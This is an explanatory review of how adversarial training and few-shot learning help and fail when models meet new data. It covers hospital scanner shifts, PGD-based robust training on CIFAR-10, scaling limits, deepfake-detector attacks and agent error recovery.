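# Limits of adversarial training and few-shot learning for adapting machine learning models to new data

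## What adapting to new data means for a trained model

Adversarial training and few-shot learning are methods for preparing a machine learning model for data that its original training did not cover. In adversarial training, developers train the model on inputs built to make it fail. In few-shot learning, the model has to learn a new class or task from a handful of examples. Researchers have worked on both for more than a decade, with image classifiers, game-playing programs and language models. Both methods have produced gains, but they tend to stop working when the data differs too much from what the developers prepared the model for.

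### Training, weights and the training distribution

A neural network, the kind of model behind nearly all current AI, contains a large set of numbers called weights, which determine how it turns an input (a photograph, a sentence) into an output (a label, the next word). An algorithm sets the weights during training. It runs an example through the network, measures how wrong the output was, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, then repeats this with more examples, sometimes billions of times. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, whatever new inputs the model receives.

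The training distribution is the range of inputs or tasks, with their frequencies, from which the training data was drawn. Generalisation means doing well on inputs or tasks that were not in that data. It is much easier when the new cases come from the same distribution, and much machine learning theory assumes that they do. In an MIT lecture in autumn 2024, the computer scientist Sara Beery told students that this assumption is "never true in the real world", if only because the world keeps changing after data collection ends. A distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the data a model receives in use.

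For example, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks to read chest X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States, then ran the networks on films from Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. For each film, a network scores every possible finding and flags those whose scores pass a cut-off, which the team had tuned on NIH films.

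The networks' scores held up fairly well on new data. They are commonly measured by AUROC, the chance that a random film with the finding scores higher than a random film without it, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Averaged over eight findings, one network's AUROC fell from 0.857 at NIH to 0.824 at Stanford. It rose in Hanoi, on a slightly different set of findings, probably because a panel of five radiologists had agreed on the labels there, whereas the NIH labels came from written reports. The cut-offs applied to the scores transferred poorly. The network caught 42% of the films that showed edema, fluid in the lungs, at its home hospital but only 0.8% at Stanford. Some detection rates improved, with the other network's rate for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, rising from about 50% to 70%.

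A move between hospitals changes several things at once. Stanford's patients were older, as far as the records show, and in most of its films the beam passed through the chest in the opposite direction from most NIH films. Guo, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance*, came closer to isolating the scanner's effect. They split seven public datasets by scanner manufacturer, trained networks on one side of each split and tested them on both. A network trained to find prostate tumours in MRI scans from Siemens machines reached an AUROC of 0.791 on other Siemens scans but 0.505, about chance level, on scans from other makers. Training on the other makers' scans and testing on Siemens ones lowered the AUROC by only 0.035. For CT scans the average drop was about 0.02, and the team suspects this is because manufacturers have standardised CT far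 more than MRI.

A model does not always fail on scans from a new machine. In *External validation of a top-ranked model*, Hahlbohm, Starke and colleagues (2026) tested a program that had come second in a 2020 competition to find blood clots in the lungs on CT. On 1,038 patients from their own hospital in Dresden, it reached an AUROC of 0.94. They chose the cut-offs using the Dresden scans, however, so the problem seen at Stanford could not appear. They also cite a review in which 81% of the algorithms did worse on outside data, nearly a quarter of them by 0.1 or more.

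Such losses occur partly because a network will use anything in its training data that predicts the answer, including features unrelated to disease. *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift* (Pritha, Wang and Hu, 2026) examined liver scans in which cirrhosis accounted for 38% of the cases on one scanner and 61% on another. A model that recognises the scanner can use that information to help predict cirrhosis, but this does not help with scans from a machine absent from its training data.

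The usual test can hide this sort of problem because it mixes data from all the scanners into both the training and test sets. Tested that way, one of the team's models scored 0.726 for cirrhosis on the third scanner. When they kept that scanner out of training, the score was 0.171, far worse than guessing. They traced the gap to a processing fault that had blanked out the liver in a quarter of all examinations.

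### Three kinds of novelty

In the hospital example, the inputs change but the task, including what counts as edema, stays the same. The same kind of change occurs when snow covers a street that appears only in summer in a driving system's training data, or when a camera maker's update slightly alters every picture. Nobody chooses these inputs to cause harm, so it makes sense to measure the model's average failure rate.

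That average means much less once an opponent chooses the inputs. A failure rate of one in a thousand may be tolerable when cases arrive by chance, but it offers almost no protection when someone can search for the one bad case and submit it repeatedly. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed so that a model gets it wrong. The textbook demonstration starts with a photograph of a pig that a classifier labels correctly and adds a pattern too faint for a person to notice. The pattern looks like random noise, but an algorithm has computed it to push the classifier towards another label.

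Real attackers often use cruder methods than that. A guide to attacks on machine learning from the US standards agency NIST (2025) describes attackers who evaded a commercial phishing-page detector by cropping, masking and blurring images. It also mentions a face recognition service that counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks in the second half of 2020, some by people wearing masks.

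New tasks pose another kind of problem. The networks that Chapagai and colleagues trained have outputs for fourteen findings. If a hospital wants a fifteenth, robustness to unfamiliar scanners or adversarial pixel changes won't provide it, because the model must first learn what the new finding is. The same applies to a puzzle whose rule the solver must infer, or a game that comes without instructions.

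### What the two methods were for

Researchers devised adversarial training to make models hold up against opponents. Developers search for inputs, or train opposing players, that make the current model fail, then adjust the weights so that it gets those cases right. For images, this is a min-max problem in which the attacker raises the error and training lowers it. NIST counts adversarial training among the few defences that have withstood serious attacks, but notes that the model usually loses some accuracy on unaltered data and that training takes much more computation because every round needs new attacks.

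Adversarial training searches for altered inputs within limits that the developers set in advance, such as a small maximum change to each pixel. Beery pointed out that a network trained this way would probably still be fooled by a conspicuous printed sticker designed to fool it, because a sticker is a different sort of change. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) likewise reports that the protection for text filters is mostly confined to attacks seen during training.

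Few-shot learning is for new tasks. *Generalizing from a Few Examples* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) defines it as learning with only a limited number of labelled examples for the target task. With a single example, it is called one-shot learning. Many rules can fit a handful of examples, so the model needs prior knowledge to choose among them. A child can pick a stranger out of a pile of photographs after seeing a few pictures of them because the child already knows a lot about faces. In drug discovery, a model might estimate whether a new molecule is toxic from a few laboratory tests and the records of similar molecules.

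Some few-shot methods adjust a model's weights using the new examples. Others use meta-learning, which trains a model on many small tasks so that it learns the next one faster. With language models, the examples can go into the prompt, the text that a user submits, while the weights stay the same. This is called in-context learning.

Adversarial training tries to make a model robust before problems arise, which requires a good guess about what they will be, while few-shot learning adapts the model once a sample of the new data is available. Neither was an obvious fit for the ordinary hospital move. For cases like it, Beery's practical advice was that collecting training data that resembles the place of use usually works better than sophisticated algorithms.

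### Ways to change a deployed model's behaviour

The way to adapt a model with the fewest resources is to put text in its context. A language model's context is everything it can use to produce the next word, such as instructions, the conversation so far, a pasted manual, or worked examples. This method requires little more than the computation needed to process the extra words. The effect lasts only as long as the text remains in the context.

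Information stored in notes and databases lasts longer than information in a model's context. An agent, a model that uses tools such as a web browser over many steps, can write down what it has learned and read it in a later session. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents and copies the relevant passages into the context. Somebody has to build the collection and keep it correct, and the search has to find the right passage when it is needed.

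Fine-tuning changes a trained model's weights by training it further on a smaller dataset. Its price varies widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions a reported fine-tune of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 for about $10,000, and cases in which researchers needed as few as 1,000 examples, written by a stronger model. Test-time training also changes the weights, by briefly training the model on the problem it has to solve. Changing the weights can also damage abilities the model already had, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting.

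Full retraining means starting again from scratch. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading general-purpose system this way at hundreds of millions of dollars. The first stage of training alone uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Developers therefore prefer to keep a model up to date with fine-tuning and outside databases.

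Adapting a model "without retraining" means changing only its context or the notes and databases it can consult. The weights stay the same, which limits what either change can do. A database can supply a missing fact, but the model's ability to use that fact comes from its training.

A plain X-ray classifier cannot use either route because it takes images as input and has no prompt, but its cut-offs can be changed. The AUROC for edema at Stanford was still above 0.82, so a new cut-off would have recovered many of the missed films without changing any weights. It would also have produced more false alarms, and the hospital would have had to label enough local films to set it properly.

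### Error recovery

Error recovery means noticing a wrong step and returning to a good course. It matters most for agents, because their mistakes can change the situation they then have to deal with. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is looking for a flight but selects the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and types "SEA" into it. The agent recognises the problem at the next step, and three steps later it reopens the airline's site to resume the search.

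The team annotated 1,403 errors by agents built on somewhat older models and found that the agents had corrected 725 of them without help. They counted a local repair as a recovery even if the task failed later. In 172 of the 725 cases, they could not identify a separate moment when the agent noticed the error; the agent carried on and the problem went away.

*SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) applies a stricter standard and reports a much lower figure. The agent must undo the error, leave everything else intact and finish the task. In most settings with a user, it must also tell the user what happened. The best of 12 models did this in 16% of cases unaided and 27% with guidance on the repair. The starting points were also harder, since all the errors were still unrepaired when the agent took over, most came from another model's work, and at least 15 of the 129 were impossible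 to fix. Finishing the task was a poor sign of recovery. In one group of tests, 40 of the 84 runs that finished the task left the original error in place, including some with a duplicate payment.

### The ten cases

- Image classifiers trained against small pixel changes: how much protection does adversarial training buy, and at what cost on ordinary pictures?
- Training on one kind of failure and testing on another: does the protection carry over to failures that the developers did not train for?
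- A Go program retrained after each defeat: does a very strong player eventually run out of weaknesses?
- Recognising a new class of image from a few examples: how much of the success comes from the examples, and how much from earlier training?
- Small transformers (the network design behind most language models) that learn a function from their prompt: what can a network learn while its weights stay fixed?
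- A language model schooled only to fifth grade: can text in the prompt make up for missing education?
- The ARC-AGI tests: can a system work out the rules of an unfamiliar puzzle or game?
- Long tasks in which one mistake leads to more: why do models build on their own errors?
- Agents that must learn on the job: does experience make them better at the work?
- Changing the weights after training: what does a model gain, and what does it lose?

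## Image classifiers trained against small pixel changes

Most research on adversarial training for images uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, frogs, ships and trucks. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, each with a red, green and blue value, so a classifier receives 3,072 numbers. The best ordinary classifiers label more than 99% of the test photographs correctly. In the usual test of robustness, an attacker may change each number by up to 8/255 (about 3%) of the brightness range, which people barely notice in most pictures. After a decade of work, the best adversarially trained classifiers label about 75% of the photographs correctly under that attack.

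### How small changes add up

A linear classifier, the simplest kind, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and chooses a class according to whether the total is above or below zero. An attacker who knows the weights can raise every input that has a positive weight by 8/255 and lower every input that has a negative weight by the same amount. All 3,072 changes then push the total in the same direction. If the average size of a weight is 0.01, the score moves by

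3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96

even though the average input contributes only about 0.0003. A larger image makes this worse, because the limit per input stays the same while the number of inputs grows. Random noise does far less damage, since its effects mostly cancel out. If every weight had a size of 0.01 and a coin toss decided the direction of each change, the score would typically move by about 0.017.

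Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that small pixel changes can fool deep networks because the networks are too close to linear. Designers build them from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train. Others at the time suspected that the networks were too irregular. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, treats the network as linear around a given picture. It computes the gradient, which measures how the network's error would change with each pixel value, and then moves every pixel value by the full allowed amount in the direction that raises the error.

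"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested the attack on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a large limit on pixel changes of a quarter of the brightness range. The network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked digits. Adding freshly attacked digits throughout training reduced that error to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same maximum size left it at 86% to 90%, as the arithmetic above would suggest.

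### The min-max objective and projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put adversarial training into the form that most later work uses:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for a picture and y for its correct label. L is the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's output is, and E is the average over all pictures. S is the set of changes δ that the attacker may make, for example all those that alter no pixel value by more than 8/255. The inner part of the formula is a search for the worst allowed change to each picture, and the outer part is a search for weights that keep the loss low under that change. If the worst-case loss for a picture is low enough, no allowed attack on it can succeed.

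Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent, or PGD. With the settings common in recent work, it runs as follows:

1. Add a random change to the picture, within the limit of 8/255 per input.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each input.
3. Move each input by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss.
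4. Wherever the total change to an input now exceeds 8/255, cut it back to 8/255. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been ten rounds.

The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered picture, which keeps its original label. The worst change to a picture shifts whenever the weights do, but under certain smoothness conditions, Danskin's theorem shows that the gradient at the worst point is still the right direction for reducing the worst-case loss. Real networks don't quite meet these conditions, but the worst-case loss fell steadily in the experiments.

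The method also depends on PGD finding changes that are close to the worst possible. To check this, Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The searches ended in many different places but with very similar losses. This is good evidence that gradient-based attacks won't find anything much worse, though it doesn't rule out a rare, much worse point that such searches miss.

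Networks trained against the weaker one-step method with a large limit on pixel changes learned to classify the narrow range of altered pictures it produces, but had no resistance to PGD. Some small networks trained against PGD gave every picture the same label, although they could learn the task from unaltered pictures. A robust classifier has to label every altered picture within the limit around each original correctly, which requires a more complicated decision boundary and so a larger network.

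On MNIST, the adversarially trained network classified 98.8% of unaltered digits correctly and 89.3% under the strongest attack, with pixel changes limited to 0.3. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network's accuracy was 87.3% on unaltered pictures and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. The same design with ordinary training reached 95.2% on unaltered pictures.

### Why robust learning needs more data

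The network behind the weak CIFAR-10 result had learned to resist attacks mostly on the pictures it was trained on. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained it until it classified essentially all of the training pictures correctly under attack. Its accuracy on test pictures was about 87% without attacks and 47% with them.

They explained this with a simple model in which each class is a cloud of points with d coordinates. The centre of one cloud has values of about 1 or −1 in each coordinate, and the centre of the other is its mirror image. The noise around each centre is much larger, growing as the fourth root of d. The class is therefore hard to tell from a single coordinate, but nearly certain from all of them together. A linear classifier that uses just one labelled example as its weights classifies at least 99% of new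 points correctly.

Those weights are mostly noise, though. The noise averages out on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can choose the change to each coordinate so that the effects add up, as in the linear example above. Changing each coordinate by ε moves the score by about ε × d × d^(1/4), while a typical score is only about d away from zero. Averaging n examples shrinks the noise in the weights by a factor of √n, so the classifier needs roughly ε²√d examples to withstand the attack.

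Schmidt and colleagues proved that this many examples are enough, up to a constant, when the limit ε is not too large. They also proved that with fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, no learning algorithm can do much better than chance under attack. For CIFAR-10's 3,072 inputs, √d is about 55, but this doesn't predict how many examples CIFAR-10 needs, because the theorem leaves the constants unspecified and real photographs don't form two round clouds.

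A second model helps explain why MNIST was so much easier. Its inputs take only two values, like the nearly black-and-white pixels of the digits. Rounding each input to the nearer value removes the attacker's changes, so resisting the attack requires no extra data. On MNIST itself, a similar rounding step gave close to the best known robustness against moderate attacks.

With very little data, adversarial training can even lower robust accuracy. In *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy*, Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2023) distinguish between failures under attack where the classifier was already wrong and those where the attack changes its answer. Adversarial training reduces the second kind of failure but can increase the first.

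In their mathematical example, one coordinate determines the class, the others are noise, and there are fewer training examples than coordinates. The attack shifts training points along the informative coordinate towards the boundary between the classes, which brings the two classes closer together in that coordinate. Chance differences in the noise coordinates still separate the few training points, so the classifier relies more on the noise. The team proved that the classifier's error under attack then rises steadily with the strength of the attack used in training.

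Clarysse and colleagues found the same pattern in photographs of water birds and land birds, using an attack that added motion blur to the bird. Adversarial training increased the error under attack with 20 training images and reduced it with 50. Attacks that darkened or brightened the bird gave similar results. All of these attacks make visible changes that hide part of the information about the object. Adversarial training can therefore be counterproductive for someone with a tiny dataset who wants protection from blur or bad light. This does not explain the low scores on CIFAR-10, because adversarial training helped even with few images when the changes were small and spread over all the pixels.

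### What more computing power can buy

At Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested whether robust learning falls short simply because developers use too little data or networks that are too small. For *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, they trained eight sizes of WideResNet, a widened version of a standard image network, with between 6 million and 316 million weights. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 real training photographs, so they made more with image generators, using seven settings that ranged from crude to very realistic. The resulting datasets had 5 million to 100 million pictures.

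They then fitted formulas that predict the loss under attack. For perfectly realistic training pictures, two of these reduce to

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training pictures and the other letters are constants estimated from the runs. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. One version of the formula also predicted results well for two generator settings that the team had left out when fitting it.

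The formulas showed that the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. With the same amount of computation, a network with 79 million weights beat that 267-million-weight model by about one percentage point. The largest run used 500 million training samples, with one real photograph for every seven generated ones, and took more than 10^21 arithmetic operations. It reached 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy, the latter about 3 points above the earlier record. The robust figure comes from AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that researchers use to compare models.

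Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90% however large the network and dataset become. They also put human performance at about 90%, and estimate that reaching it would take roughly 10^30 operations. That is on the order of a billion times what their record model needed, and would take 25,000 high-end AI chips about 3,000 years.

These extrapolations go far beyond anything the team ran, and they apply to one family of networks and one training method. A better method could change the constants. The 10^30 estimate is best read as what scaling up the same method would require, and it is a strong reason to think that scale alone won't solve even this small problem.

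### Attacked pictures that no longer match their labels

The record model had misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked test pictures. To investigate why the predicted ceiling was only 90%, the team had three of its members and GPT-4, a language model that can also read images, try to classify those pictures. The people did about 25% worse on them than on the unaltered originals. Assuming that people would get the other 7,371 right, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. GPT-4's would be 85.31% on the same assumption.

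The attack had changed what some pictures showed. The team counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four participants had labelled it correctly, or if one had done so with high confidence. By that rule, 727 pictures were invalid. In 39% of these, most participants confidently saw the same wrong object as the network. The rest no longer showed anything clear.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate from the average human error that roughly 10% of attacked pictures no longer fit their labels. The 727 pictures are about 7% of the test set. People also misread some of the unaltered originals, which are tiny and blurry, so the attack did not cause the whole 10%. Both numbers are imprecise because there were only three human participants, all from the research team.

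A network that classified every picture as people do would score about 90% on this benchmark, because the attack changes some pictures so much that people no longer see the original object, yet the benchmark still counts the original label as correct. Leaving out these invalid pictures raises the record model's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%. The remaining gap is 17 points, so bad labels don't explain most of the model's errors.

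The problem also grows as models improve. A meaningless pattern is enough to fool an ordinary network, but fooling a robust one increasingly means altering features that people rely on too. Earlier research cited by the team found that pictures made by attacking a robust network are more likely to fool people. The set of invalid pictures therefore depends on the model under attack, and deleting one fixed list from the test would be unfair to some models. In the longer term, the team proposes redefining the attack so that it may produce only pictures that still fit their labels. Their early results suggest that the attacks used in training also create invalid pictures, which would mean that adversarial training sometimes teaches a network the wrong answer.

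### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on adversarial training usually report a model's clean accuracy without the figure for an ordinary model of the same design. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 184 of the 186 robust models on RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The mean gap in clean accuracy ranged from 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the dataset and the attack.

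| Dataset and limit on the attack | Robust models | Mean loss of clean accuracy, all matches | Same, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, each input by 8/255 | 98 | 7.6 points | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, total change of 0.5 (square root of the summed squares) | 20 | 3.5 points | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), each input by 8/255 | 38 | 17.5 points | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes), each input by 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 points | 8.5 points |

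The 17.5 points for CIFAR-100 are probably too high. About half of all comparisons use a related design because nobody has published a figure for the exact one. For the most robust CIFAR-100 model, the gap Bunzel reports implies that an ordinary network would reach 95.34%. The study gives the same figure for a related network on CIFAR-10, a much easier test, and a well-known network of the same family reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100, so the 95.34% may have come from the wrong dataset. The 14.0 points from exact matches are more reliable, although they are based on only ten models.

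The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the collection has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy. It has the same design as the Livermore record model, with an extra step after training that suppresses small variations in the network's internal signals. The best ordinary classifier of any design reaches 99.5% clean accuracy, so the robust model makes about 13 times as many mistakes on unaltered pictures. Whether the added robustness justifies those mistakes depends on how likely an attack is, and a photo-sorting program that nobody attacks would only become less accurate.

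### Claims of a higher record

Bunzel notes that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, but higher results have appeared elsewhere. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63% ± 0.76 on CIFAR-10 with the same limit of 8/255. The system uses no adversarial training, and its processing is partly random, so the attack has to average over 20 random runs at each step to find a useful direction. The 75.28% came from a different test, so the two results shouldn't be ranked together.

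Randomised defences also have a poor history. *Evaluating the Robustness of the “Ensemble Everything Everywhere” Defense* (2024) examined a system that combined predictions from several noisy versions of a picture and had scored 62% on CIFAR-10. The randomness and averaging had hidden the gradients that attacks follow, and standard attacks adapted to the system cut its accuracy to 11%. The 2026 defence has made a better start, having already faced an attack designed for randomised models, but its reported accuracy will be convincing only after other people have tried to break the defence. For adversarially trained models, 75.28% appears to be the highest figure so far.

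### Whether the trade-off is unavoidable

Some theoretical work treats the loss of clean accuracy as inherent in robustness. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) gives one of the clearer arguments for this. Like Schmidt and colleagues, it studies two clouds of points, and it compares the losses of a robust and an ordinary classifier on unaltered inputs. If the attacker can move each input by more than the distance between the class average and zero, the attack can make one class look like the other. Those inputs then help the ordinary classifier but not the robust one, and the gap between their losses keeps growing as the training data grows. Against a weaker attacker, the gap grows only up to a certain amount of data and eventually shrinks towards zero.

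The experiments on CIFAR-10 look more like the weaker case. In a 2025 conference paper, *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues trained the same network several times with different shares of generated pictures. With only real photographs, it reached 77.2% clean accuracy and 56.9% under 40 steps of PGD. With 90% generated pictures, it reached 94.4% and 73.8%. The network was a vision transformer, a design that does poorly on small datasets even without attacks, so part of that jump is unrelated to robustness. But raising the share of generated pictures from 50% to 90% also improved both figures, by 1 to 2.5 points.

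A larger transformer trained for much longer reached 95.76% clean and 74.97% robust accuracy. It was almost as robust as the best model on RobustBench, and its clean accuracy was about two points higher. Wu and colleagues also varied the setting that controls how much training favours robustness over clean accuracy. Raising it from 2 to 6 lowered clean accuracy by about two points, while robust accuracy stayed near 71%.

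Two smaller results also suggest that adversarial training need not reduce accuracy on unaltered images. In the 2014 experiments on MNIST, it slightly reduced the error on unaltered digits, and two of the models in VanillaBench beat their ordinary counterparts by about 0.4 points. But none of this shows that the loss of clean accuracy has been eliminated. Wu and colleagues did not report what an ordinary transformer would achieve with the same generated images and training time, and it would probably improve too. On CIFAR-100, their best model had 82.45% clean accuracy but only 44.07% robust accuracy.

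The loss seen so far has shrunk with better data and longer training, so the claim that the trade-off is unavoidable is too strong for most of it. The claim is more plausible for pictures in which a change of 8/255 can turn one object into another, because no amount of data will make the original label fit the changed picture. For other pictures, reducing the loss has taken tens or hundreds of millions of generated pictures for a task with 50,000 real ones. Bartoldson and colleagues also found that robustness stops improving at a lower level when the generated pictures are less realistic.

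## Training on one kind of failure and testing on another

The CIFAR-10 classifiers were trained and tested on the same kind of change, in which no pixel value moved by more than 8/255. Attackers can make other kinds of change, and a deployed model also has to deal with new cameras, subjects and tasks. Adversarial training usually gives partial protection against related attacks and little against very different ones. It has also had some useful side effects on ordinary pictures. With language models, the results depend a lot on whether the training data contains only examples of good behaviour or also the reasons for it.

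### Detectors of faked faces

A deepfake is a picture or video in which software has altered or invented someone's face. Detectors search for the faint traces the software leaves, such as odd textures or unusual patterns in how quickly brightness varies across the picture. An attacker can hide these traces with changes too small for people to notice.

In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) of the technology company Thales trained five detectors against three attacks. (DUMB stands for the ways an attacker's set-up can differ from the defender's: the source of the data, the model's design and the balance between classes.) The attacks were the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step; PGD, a stronger attack that repeats such steps; and FPBA, which targets AI-generated images and disturbs both the pixels and the brightness patterns. No attack could change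 a pixel value by more than 9/255.

For each kind of training, the team trained every detector from scratch on FaceForensics++, a collection of real and faked faces. Attacked pictures made up 20% of the training data. The team then ran all three attacks on test pictures from the same collection. The table gives the average percentage of attacked pictures that the five detectors misclassified, with the lowest and highest results in parentheses.

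| Attack used in training | Tested on PGD | Tested on FGSM | Tested on FPBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6 | 71.7 | 85.8 |
| PGD | 0.1 (0.01–0.3) | 31 (7–43) | 30 (11–38) |
| FGSM | 51 (8–72) | 0.4 (0.05–1.4) | 43 (25–69) |
| FPBA | 52 (39–66) | 32 (14–48) | 1.4 (0.01–6.7) |
| All three | 0.1 (0.1–0.2) | 1.6 (0.3–4.6) | 1.8 (0.1–7.3) |

The detectors almost never failed on the attack they had trained on. The success rates of the other attacks also fell by about half or more, but those attacks still worked on 30% to 52% of pictures on average, and an attacker needs only one that works. The results varied a lot between detectors. After PGD training, FGSM fooled Xception, a general-purpose image network, on 7% of pictures, but it fooled SPSL, which looks for traces in an image's frequencies, on 43%.

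Training on all three attacks brought every average success rate below 2%, but none of the attacks was then new to the detectors. When the team left one attack out of training, the omitted attack succeeded on 30% to 36% of pictures. This was an improvement in resistance to PGD, which had succeeded on more than 50% of pictures after training on FGSM or FPBA alone. Resistance to FPBA did not improve, since it succeeded on 36% of pictures after training on PGD and FGSM together and on 30% after training on PGD alone.

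This test is easier than the ones for CIFAR-10 because the team computed the attacked pictures on the original detectors and did not recompute them for the retrained ones. An attacker who targeted the retrained detectors directly would probably succeed far more often, so the near-zero figures don't show that the detectors had become immune to PGD. Serrano and colleagues also say PGD training cut attack success from 99.6% to 20.2%, but the first figure is for PGD alone and the second is the average for all three attacks, which was 85.7% before the training.

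The protection disappeared when the detectors were tested on Celeb-DF-V2, a second collection made with a face-swapping method that does not appear in FaceForensics++. Detectors without adversarial training misclassified 53% of its attacked pictures, averaged over the three attacks. The figure was 58% after PGD training, 66% after FGSM training, and 59% after training on all three attacks. Only training on FPBA lowered it, to just under 50%. Random guessing would also get about half of the pictures wrong, so none of these detectors was of much use under attack. The team suspects that the detectors had adapted too closely to the patterns in the attacked training pictures.

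However, every kind of adversarial training made the detectors slightly better at judging unattacked pictures from Celeb-DF-V2, whose faces were new to them, even though it made most attacks on those faces more successful. The average AUROC on unattacked pictures rose from 0.798 to between 0.817 and 0.829 on Celeb-DF-V2 and stayed within about 0.01 of its original 0.954 on FaceForensics++.

### Attempts to widen the protection

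Developers can't train on every attack, partly because they don't know them all. At the NeurIPS conference in 2022, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, asked when protection against one set of changes, S, extends to a larger set, T, that contains it. Their answer uses a quantity they call variation:

V(T) = E [ max over x₁ and x₂ in T(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ ]

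Here T(x) contains every version of the picture x that the attacker may produce, and h gives the network's internal features or, in most of their experiments, its scores for each class. Variation is therefore the largest distance between the scores for two allowed versions of the same picture, averaged over all pictures. They proved that

loss under T − loss under S ≤ c × V(T)

where c is a constant that depends on the network's last stage and on how the developer measures loss. If the scores barely move anywhere within T, an attacker gains little from having the larger set.

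The developer can't compute V(T) without knowing T, but can compute V(S) and keep it small. This helps if V(T) is never more than some fixed multiple of V(S). Dai and colleagues proved that such a multiple exists for certain linear networks, and they measured it on 315 saved versions of a deeper network. Raising the limit on changes to each pixel value from 8/255 to 16/255 increased the variation by a factor of at most 1.72. Starting from a limit of 0.5 on the total change and also allowing changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value increased it by a factor of up to 16, which gives a very weak guarantee.

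Their method, variation regularisation, adds a penalty for variation to the usual adversarial training loss. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 test pictures that one network classified correctly. Both versions trained against changes of up to 8/255. In the rows for other attacks, a picture counts as correct only if the network also withstands the attack used in training.

| Test | Adversarial training | With the variation penalty |
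|---|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures | 82.8 | 72.9 |
| Changes of up to 8/255 | 47.5 | 48.8 |
| Changes of up to 12/255 | 28.1 | 33.7 |
| Total change of up to 1 | 24.9 | 24.4 |
| Slightly shifted pixels | 4.4 | 18.6 |
| Altered colours | 47.5 | 48.8 |
| All of these attacks | 2.5 | 12.6 |

Even without the penalty, the protection carried over completely to altered colours, but it almost vanished when the attacker could shift pixels slightly. The penalty helped most where the network had been weakest. However, it lowered clean accuracy by ten points, and the attacker could still defeat the network on seven pictures out of eight by choosing the best attack for each. The trade-off was better for a network that had trained with a limit on the total change. Its accuracy against shifted pixels rose from under 1% to 34%, while its clean accuracy fell by only about three points.

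Some new attacks will get through, so a later method is designed to shorten the time until the model recovers. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025), Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues first trained a network against a known attack for 100 passes through the data, then fine-tuned it for ten passes each time a new attack appeared. Plain fine-tuning weakened the protection against earlier attacks. To prevent this, the team penalised the distance between the network's scores for an unaltered picture and its scores for the worst attacked version. They proved that these distances limit how much the losses under two attacks can differ, even if neither attack includes the other.

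The penalty raised accuracy under the worst of three attacks by 5.48 points in one series of experiments. A version that used random noise instead of a computed attack took less computation and also helped against new attacks when the team used it in initial training. But during fine-tuning, the network needed the full penalty to keep its earlier protection. The method can start only after somebody has discovered the new attack and told the defenders about it.

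### New tasks and natural changes

The small gains on unaltered Celeb-DF-V2 faces fit earlier research that used adversarial training to improve ordinary image recognition. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) studied transfer learning, where developers take a network trained on a large dataset and adapt it to a smaller task. The large dataset was ImageNet, with over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and the smaller tasks included distinguishing types of food, aircraft and pets.

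The adversarially trained networks were less accurate on ImageNet but usually did better on the new tasks, whether the team trained only a new final layer or fine-tuned the whole network. A plausible reason is that adversarial training discourages a network from relying on faint patterns that happen to predict ImageNet's labels, leaving features closer to the shapes and textures that people use. Those features are more likely to matter in another dataset. The best attack strength for training differed from task to task, so a developer would have to try several.

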